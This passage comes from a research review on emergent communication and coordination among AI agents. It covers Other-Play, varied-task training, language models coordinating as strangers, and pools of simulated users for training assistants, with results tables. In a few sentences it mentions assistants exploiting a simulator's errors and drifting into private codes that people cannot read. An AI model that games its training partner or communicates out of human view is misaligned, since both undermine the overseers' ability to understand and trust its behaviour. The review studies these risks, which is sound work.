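In one version, the channel shuffled the five symbols at the start of every training game and kept that order until the game ended. A memorised code no longer worked, so the student had to learn the symbols from the demonstration. Success with strangers rose to 96%. In another version, the channel replaced individual symbols at random. Success with strangers reached 98% when it replaced 30% of the symbols. It was only 49% when the channel replaced all of them, because the teacher no longer had to learn to produce a clear code.

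Cope and Schoots point out that shuffling all the symbols is a form of Other-Play. Shuffling would make English useless along with any private language. An agent trained this way would learn to pick up a new vocabulary at the start of each conversation, so a person would have to define every word before using it. The method could suit project names or temporary abbreviations, which have no settled meaning.

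Strangers can communicate without a demonstration if the messages differ in a way both sides can discover. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) imagined a robot that signals by moving, with some signals using more energy than others. It had 17 signals at five energy levels for five meanings, some of which came up much more often than others. The best code uses low-energy signals for common meanings. Agents that trained in ordinary pairs scored 0.95 with their partners but 0.24 with strangers, because different pairs chose different signals from those that used equal energy.

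Other-Play solved this by treating signals of equal cost as synonyms. Bullard and colleagues also developed a program that finds the synonyms automatically. It trains several pairs separately, looks for relabellings that turn one pair's code into another's, and treats them as symmetries in the next round of training. The table gives the scores with strangers.

| Signals | All meanings equally common | Some meanings more common |
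|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Costly | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Both differences are necessary because strangers have to match the signal that takes the least effort with the most common meaning. If all signals took equal effort, or all meanings were equally common, they could identify only one half of that match.

*Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which simulated bodies communicated ten meanings by gesture. An observer that had learned from a population of already trained agents understood new agents about 34% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common meaning. This rose to about 61% when the researchers first trained the senders to save energy and then gave the observer only the energy of each gesture. Learning from many senders helped the observer little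 until their codes shared a feature it could use.

A stranger who knows the costs and frequencies can predict these codes, but like the codes that a length penalty favours, they need not resemble English.

### Varied tasks instead of varied partners

Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent trained in many different kitchens might learn habits closer to people's, even if it practised only with itself. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a program that could generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens.

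A simpler game shows why it might work. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must move to different green squares. If the grid never changes, a pair can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", and each agent will then fail with a partner that learned the reverse. If the squares and starting positions change in every game, fixed directions stop working and the agents have to watch each other. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with new partners on a grid they had never seen, close to an ideal player's 0.955.

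Jha and colleagues trained Overcooked agents for 3 billion steps with each method. The agents trained on varied kitchens did better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play or E3T, a method that adds randomness to the partner's moves. This held even in the five standard kitchens, where only the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents had trained. In 100 new kitchens, those agents scored zero.

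Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The varied-kitchen agent scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T. But people rated it the most enjoyable and least frustrating partner, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it sometimes lost points by adapting to a person's poor strategy, so the score alone doesn't fully measure its value as a partner.

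Combining varied kitchens with E3T's random partners worked worse than varied kitchens alone, scoring 28 in the standard kitchens compared with 131. The combined method's training reward was also half as high after the same amount of training, and the researchers suspect that it needs larger networks and more time.

Varied tasks may help less with language, because language allows vastly more equally good codes than a simple game does. When Jha and colleagues added a second pair of target squares to the simple game, the number of equally good solutions rose from two to four, and the varied-grid agents' score with strangers fell from 0.931 to 0.404, though this was still better than Fictitious Co-Play's 0.251.

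Words also stay useful when the task changes. A rule such as "red goes up" fails once the squares move, but a pair that calls the ball "cup" can do so in every room and game. Changing the tasks should therefore discourage conventions tied to one situation, such as using "the usual one" for a particular picture, but it would not stop a pair from consistently swapping words.

### Language models that meet as strangers

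Language models share a vocabulary, which should help them coordinate in these games. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does. In one of the games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal.

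If Alice and Bob both know what the light means, they earn 10. If they haven't agreed on a meaning, guessing from the light earns 0 on average, so strangers should remove the wall and take the certain 5. They can also leave the game early for a small reward.

Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that the light's meaning was arbitrary, but decided that "on" would usually mean a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant a dog. Several models turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it.

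Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made coordination worse. When told this, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. Most models had no stable idea of which convention was natural, though they acted as if they did. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, since it used the light consistently and coordinated well with itself.

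More capable models did not reliably do better. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best strategy for playing with strangers, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Calling the signals "red light" and "blue light" instead of "on" and "off", or translating the rules into German, also changed what several models did, even though the rewards stayed the same.

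These models had not trained together, so their failures are not evidence of private codes. They do show that models fluent in English can interpret a new signal differently, and that a model may act as if any partner would make the same guess. Training with partners that guess differently might correct this, but Hayler and colleagues tried an easier remedy. They gave all the models the same written principles for coordinating with strangers, without assigning a meaning to the light. Pairs of different models then consistently removed the wall and earned the 5 points. Principles from an automated search sometimes worked better than those the researchers wrote by hand.

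## Pools of simulated users for training language-model assistants

Developers who train a language-model assistant usually have another language model play the user. Most of the studies below freeze this simulated user, so it cannot adapt to the assistant and the two cannot develop a private language.

An assistant can fit itself to a single simulator even if the simulator is frozen. Cogswell and colleagues' questioner lost much of its English although its answerer never changed. An assistant can also come to rely on how a simulator behaves, for example if the simulator always states its requests clearly and in full. People could still read such an assistant's messages, so this is not a private code, but the assistant would serve them badly if they behaved differently from the simulator.

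With a pool of frozen simulators, the assistant maximises its average reward over the pool, as in Fictitious Co-Play, but some partners can count for more than others:

Σ pₖ J(π, uₖ), with the sum running over the simulators *k*.

Here J(π, uₖ) is the reward that assistant π receives with simulator uₖ, and pₖ is how often the program picks that simulator. The designs differ in how they set pₖ and, more importantly, in where the simulators come from.

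### Simulators that keep learning

Some simulators have been trained along with the dialogue system rather than kept frozen. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) describes work that first trains a dialogue system and a simulator on human conversations, then improves both by reinforcement learning. In *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022), both learned from a single reward, which was 1 if the conversation met the user's goals and 0 otherwise, so they were as free to drift as Lee and colleagues' translators. The two negotiating models in *IB-RL* also learned together.

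A simulator can keep learning more safely if it is rewarded for resembling people. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) built a simulator of a mental health chatbot's users by fine-tuning a language model on real users' messages. They then improved it in rounds. In each round, they trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell real conversations from simulated ones. They sampled eight alternatives to each of the simulator's least convincing messages and trained the simulator to prefer the one the discriminator rated most realistic. Three rounds restored much of the variety in wording that fine-tuning had removed. The simulator was not rewarded for the chatbot's success, so it had no incentive to develop a private code with the chatbot.

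### Choosing among simulators during training

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, trained a restaurant-booking system with four frozen user simulators. Two followed handwritten rules, one with template sentences and the other with sentences retrieved from existing dialogues. The third was a small neural network that also used templates, and the fourth was based on GPT, an early language model. The system received a reward of 1 for a successful booking, −1 for a failure and −0.1 for each extra turn.

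This system could not have drifted from English, because fixed templates supplied its words. Training changed only which action it took next, such as asking for a detail or offering a restaurant, so the experiment tests whether a pool of simulated users prevents overfitting to one user's behaviour.

The simplest version picked each simulator with equal probability. An adaptive version did so for the first 40,000 steps, then favoured the simulators with which the system was doing badly. Every 2,000 steps, the program measured the success rate sⱼ with each simulator in 200 conversations. It then set

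wⱼ = 1 / (sⱼ + bⱼ − 0.75 × lowest success rate) and pⱼ = wⱼ / Σ wᵢ,

where bⱼ = √(2 ln *t* / Tⱼ), *t* is the number of steps so far and Tⱼ is the number of times the program has picked simulator *j*. If there are two simulators, the success rates are 95% and 80%, and bⱼ is small enough to ignore, the weights are 1/0.35 and 1/0.20. The program then picks the harder simulator 64% of the time.

The term bⱼ comes from a standard algorithm, where it makes neglected options more likely to be chosen. In the published formula, it does the reverse, because a larger bⱼ lowers the weight. Liu and colleagues found that training was slower without the term, but their comparison also removed the subtraction. In the example above, the simpler rule would pick the harder simulator only 54% of the time, close to an even chance.

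The table gives success rates with the simulators used in training, with three held-out simulators and with people.

| Trained with | Training simulators | Held-out simulators | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and templates | 97.5% | 80.7% | 76% |
| Rules and retrieved sentences | 90.0% | 92.3% | 84% |
| Neural network and templates | 99.0% | 72.3% | 34% |
| GPT | 82.0% | 81.8% | 58% |
| All four, equal probability | 91.6% | 93.4% | 92% |
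| All four, adaptive | 91.6% | 94.7% | 92% |

The system trained with the neural simulator overfit badly to its frozen partner, succeeding 99% of the time in training but 34% of the time with people. Both pooled systems did better with people than any system trained with one simulator, although the lead over the best single-simulator system was only 46 successes to 42 in 50 conversations. Adaptive sampling mainly made training faster.

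The system trained with the best single simulator also came close to the one trained with the pool, succeeding with the held-out simulators 92.3% of the time compared with 94.7%. This seems to be because that simulator retrieved its sentences. The two rule-based simulators made decisions in the same way and differed only in how they produced sentences, yet the system trained with the one that used templates succeeded only 54.0% of the time with the one that used retrieval.

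Liu and colleagues then trained a system with a pool of three simulators that excluded the retrieval simulator. This system succeeded with the retrieval simulator about 55% of the time, compared with about 89% when that simulator was in the pool. The two simulators added to the template simulator had therefore taught the system almost nothing more about handling unfamiliar phrasing. Across all seven simulators, the system averaged 85.4%, less than the 91.7% of the system trained with the retrieval simulator alone. These results suggest that the choice of simulators matters, although Liu and colleagues conclude that their method is insensitive to it.

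The simulators in a pool also have to stay mixed throughout training. When the researchers trained the system with one simulator after another, its success rate with the retrieval simulator fell from 93.0% to 59.5% after training with the neural simulator, and to 47.5% after training with GPT.

### Forty personas played by one model

Language models made pools much easier to build, because a developer can write a new persona instead of a new program. In *Strength Lies in Differences!*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) used 40 personas to train an agent for two tasks in which the user resists. The agent tried to buy an item cheaply in one task and to persuade someone to donate to charity in the other.

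GPT-4 wrote the personas by combining one of five personality traits, such as openness or neuroticism, with one of four decision-making styles. GPT-3.5 played all the users, and its instructions also listed ways to resist, such as doubting the charity or claiming to have too little money to give. In each iteration, the program drew one of the 40 simulators with a probability based on how common its persona type was. The types were balanced, so each simulator was about equally likely to be drawn. The published method does not describe any later adjustment for difficulty.

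As in Liu and colleagues' study, training did not change how the agent wrote. A small network learned to choose a strategy, such as proposing a price or telling a personal story, and a language model turned that strategy into a message. In some versions, the language model also inferred what the user wanted and would probably do next, and passed these inferences to the network.

For the purchases, Zhang and colleagues measured how far the price had moved towards the buyer's target:

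bargain score = (deal price − seller's target) / (buyer's target − seller's target).

If the seller wants $285 for a bicycle and the buyer wants to pay $142, a deal at $228 scores 0.40. A failed negotiation scores 0.

| Simulators in training | Infers the user's aims | Deals reached | Bargain score | Donations secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 58.6% | 0.31 | 32.3% |
| 10 | no | 63.8% | 0.35 | 47.0% |
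| 40 | no | 69.9% | 0.39 | 51.3% |
| 1 | yes | 57.7% | 0.35 | 44.0% |
| 10 | yes | 67.0% | 0.35 | 47.3% |
| 40 | yes | 68.9% | 0.41 | 55.3% |

More simulators generally helped. But the single simulator had no persona, so going from 1 to 10 changed both the number and kind of partners. Going from 10 to 40 is a cleaner comparison, and it raised the donation rate by 4 points without the inferred aims and by 8 with them.

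Training with the single simulator also produced uneven results, raising the rate of deals with open personas by 23 points but lowering it slightly with neurotic ones. In the price negotiations, performance declined after about 600 training conversations, as one would expect if the agent were overfitting to one user. Agents trained with a pool learned more slowly for the first 400 conversations but then overtook the agent trained with the single simulator.

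The best agent also varied its strategies more between personas and less within each one. It had learned to tell users apart and treat them differently. This is useful in an assistant, but it can also sustain a separate code for each partner.

GPT-3.5 played all 300 test users behind these results, and their personas came from the same 20 combinations as the training personas. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the test personas included the 40 used in training. The test therefore shows how well the agent handled new descriptions of familiar kinds of user, and it would not reveal any habit common to everything GPT-3.5 writes. Twenty crowdworkers also talked to the agents, producing 50 conversations per agent. The full method did better than an untrained agent and the agent trained with one simulator, so at least part of the benefit carried over to people.

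Zhang and colleagues checked their simulators by asking annotators to compare them with real users. For single replies, the annotators found the simulator more natural in 45% of comparisons and the real user more natural in 18%. The researchers took this as evidence that the simulators were reliable, but it could equally be a sign that the simulators write more smoothly than real users and so don't behave like them.

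### An experiment that changed only the simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much realism matters. They trained copies of one assistant, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, and kept everything except the simulator the same. All four simulators used the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5:

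- Plain role-play: the model received instructions to act as a user with a particular aim.
- Real openings: a real person's message opened the conversation, and the model wrote the rest of the user's messages.
- Personas: the instructions included a randomly drawn description, such as an impatient user who expects short answers.
- Fine-tuned: the researchers trained the model to reproduce what people had written in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

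Each simulated conversation had up to five exchanges. The simulator was given the user's aim, taken from a real conversation, but the assistant had to infer it. Two other language models read the conversation and scored it from 0 to 10, and the assistant learned from the average score. Since these judges read the assistant's words, gibberish would presumably have lowered its reward even if the simulator had responded well.

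The researchers tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that were not in the training data. The assistant wrote the next reply in each conversation, and a different set of judges checked it against a list of requirements written for that conversation. The researchers also had the assistants converse with other simulators. One was a second fine-tuned model, which was trained on later WildChat conversations and was not used to train the assistants. Scores in the last two columns are out of 100.

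| Simulator in training | Wins over the initial assistant | Requirements met | Score with plain role-play | Score with the held-out simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial assistant) | – | 51.1% | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Personas | 61.3% | 57.7% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

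The assistant trained with random personas beat the one trained with plain role-play in 56.6% of the WildBench comparisons, but it beat the one trained with real openings in only 51.0%, which is within the margin of error. A single fine-tuned simulator helped more than many personas, much as a human model had helped more than a population of agents in Carroll and colleagues' cooking game.

The four trained assistants scored within about one point of each other with the plain role-player but up to ten points apart with the held-out simulator, so testing with the plain role-player alone would have hidden almost all of the difference between them. The held-out simulator favours the assistant trained with a similar simulator, since both simulators learned from WildChat users. But that assistant also scored highest with the persona simulator, which was not used in its training.

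Using a more capable model to role-play users did not close the gap with fine-tuned simulators. When Suh and colleagues switched the role-playing model to the newer 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the resulting assistants beat the initial one 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, neither significantly different from the original 61.3%. Among fine-tuned simulators, switching to the 32-billion-parameter model raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. This is presumably because a stronger model writes better messages when it role-plays, whereas training on people's messages leads it to imitate them more closely.

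Finally, 283 people worked with the assistants on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose one, and continued from it for at least five turns. The researchers compared the initial assistant, the one trained with plain role-play and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
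|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play against initial | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned against initial | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned against plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the plain role-player had raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points but made no detectable difference to people. The study did not include the assistant trained with personas, so the evidence for that assistant's advantage over plain role-play comes only from automated tests. Writing tasks may also favor the fine-tuned simulator, whose advantage over plain role-play on WildBench was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and was not significant in mathematics or coding.

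None of these tests looked for language drift. Participants called some replies from the assistant trained with plain role-play stiff or generic, which suggests poor adaptation to people more than a private code. Suh and colleagues think the role-player's messages were too predictable and cooperative, so the assistant never learned to deal with users who are vague, change their minds or leave things out.

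A fine-tuned simulator learns how people respond to the assistants in its data, but a new assistant may lead the conversation somewhere those people never went. The simulator's replies then become less realistic, and the assistant can learn to exploit the errors. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns. However, an assistant trained this way might not learn to ask questions that only help much later in a conversation. Developers could also keep retraining the simulator on new conversations between people and the assistant, but this would require collecting more human data.

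### Tests with unfamiliar simulators

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, October 2026) extends the comparison to agents that use tools. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations, including some in which users had reported why they wrote each message. They also had it practise with a frozen customer-service agent and rewarded it for 13 realistic behaviours, such as gradually changing the requirements or failing to answer a question. They then froze the simulator and trained a new agent with it, so simulator and agent never learned at the same time.

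The agent did better than one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. Across eight environments, its average score rose from 26.10 to 29.54. It scored higher with each of nine simulators that neither agent had encountered, by 1.46 to 4.55 points. Training with one frozen simulator, rather than a pool, was therefore enough to improve results with many others. But GPT-5.5 and the new simulator differed in size, base model and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human data as Suh and colleagues' did. Phan and colleagues did not test the trained agents with people.

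An agent's advantage with its own training partner can be short-lived. In *Not Every User Says It All* (October 2026), Bao, Zhang and colleagues trained small customer-service agents, each with one of two OpenAI models as the user, gpt-oss-20b or the larger gpt-oss-120b. They tested each agent with both users after four and eight passes through the training tasks.

| User in training | Passes | Success with the 20b user | Success with the 120b user |
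|---|---|---|---|
| 20b | 4 | 41.2% | 36.3% |
| 120b | 4 | 37.3% | 45.1% |
| 20b | 8 | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| 120b | 8 | 46.1% | 44.1% |

After four passes, each agent outscored the other when paired with the simulated user it had trained with, by 3.9 points for the smaller user and 8.8 for the larger. After eight passes, the agent trained with the larger user scored higher with the smaller user, and the two agents tied with the larger user. Whether agents appeared to adapt to their own simulator therefore depended on when training stopped.

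The researchers trained each agent only once, and each percentage comes from 102 conversations, so leads of 3.9 and 8.8 points amount to four and nine conversations. Bao and colleagues consider these differences small enough to be noise. Matched partners may still have an advantage, but one checkpoint from one run is a poor way to measure it.

Their main experiments deleted each sentence of the user's reply with a probability of 0, 0.2 or 0.4 before it reached the agent. Rotating among these three conditions in training did not reliably prepare agents for incomplete replies. On a set of booking tasks with a deletion probability of 0.4, rotation raised the larger agent's success rate from 74.6% to 77.8%, which is within the variation between runs, and lowered the smaller agent's from 63.7% to 52.0%. Variety may help little when the agent cannot tell from the final reward which of its turns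 dealt well with a difficult user.

### How many partners forty personas are worth

Forty personas played by one model may protect an assistant much less than 40 independent partners would. As explained earlier, adding partners averages out their individual quirks but not the ones they have in common. If *c* is the share of the variation in partners' quirks that all of them have in common, *n* partners cancel individual quirks only as well as

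*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*c*]

fully independent ones. This follows from setting the remaining variance, *c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*, equal to the 1/*m* that *m* independent partners would leave.

| Share in common | 4 personas | 40 personas | Unlimited personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 13.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |

No one has measured *c* for these simulators, so the numbers are only illustrative. But if half the variation is shared across personas, 40 personas are equivalent to two independent partners, and writing another thousand would not help.

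How much the simulated users' quirks overlap probably depends on the kind of quirk. A persona changes what the simulated user wants and how patient or suspicious it is, so 40 personas may haggle very differently. But they all use the same weights to interpret the assistant's messages. If the model interprets an ambiguous phrase in an unusual way, all 40 users are likely to do the same, and the assistant can adopt the phrase without being misunderstood in training. Personas therefore add the least variety in how messages are interpreted, which is the variety that matters most for preventing private language. Carmeli and colleagues' test of GPT-4o's invented words suggests that the risk is greater if the assistant comes from the same model family as the simulated users.

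Models can also exaggerate the personas they play. Phan and colleagues cite evidence that models overact when they follow written instructions about behaviour, and that the exaggeration depends on the model. An "impatient" user may therefore be a caricature shaped partly by the model playing it.

Simulated users built on different models can interpret messages differently, phrase their own differently and make different mistakes. *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) used a pool of user models trained the same way from different initial parameters. Models from different developers should vary more, but they can still share large errors. Phan and colleagues tested one fixed agent on customer-service tasks, and it succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people. When three leading models from different companies played the customer, it succeeded between 82.4%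 and 84.4% of the time. A pool of those three models would therefore also have overstated the agent's success rate with real people by about 20 percentage points.

Human data can correct this kind of shared error because it moves the simulators' average behaviour towards people's. Simulators trained to imitate users came within about 10 points of the human success rate in the same test. A single fine-tuned model can also supply variety. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned from many people and can write like a different one in each conversation, which may be why it was a better partner than one model playing a range of invented personas.

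Simulators trained on the same human data will also share its biases. The people in Suh and colleagues' training data wrote in English to one of two chatbots between April 2023 and May 2024. Ten different models fine-tuned on those conversations would all learn from the same users. Adding customer-service transcripts, or conversations with people who have less experience of chatbots, would give the simulators more varied human behaviour to learn from.
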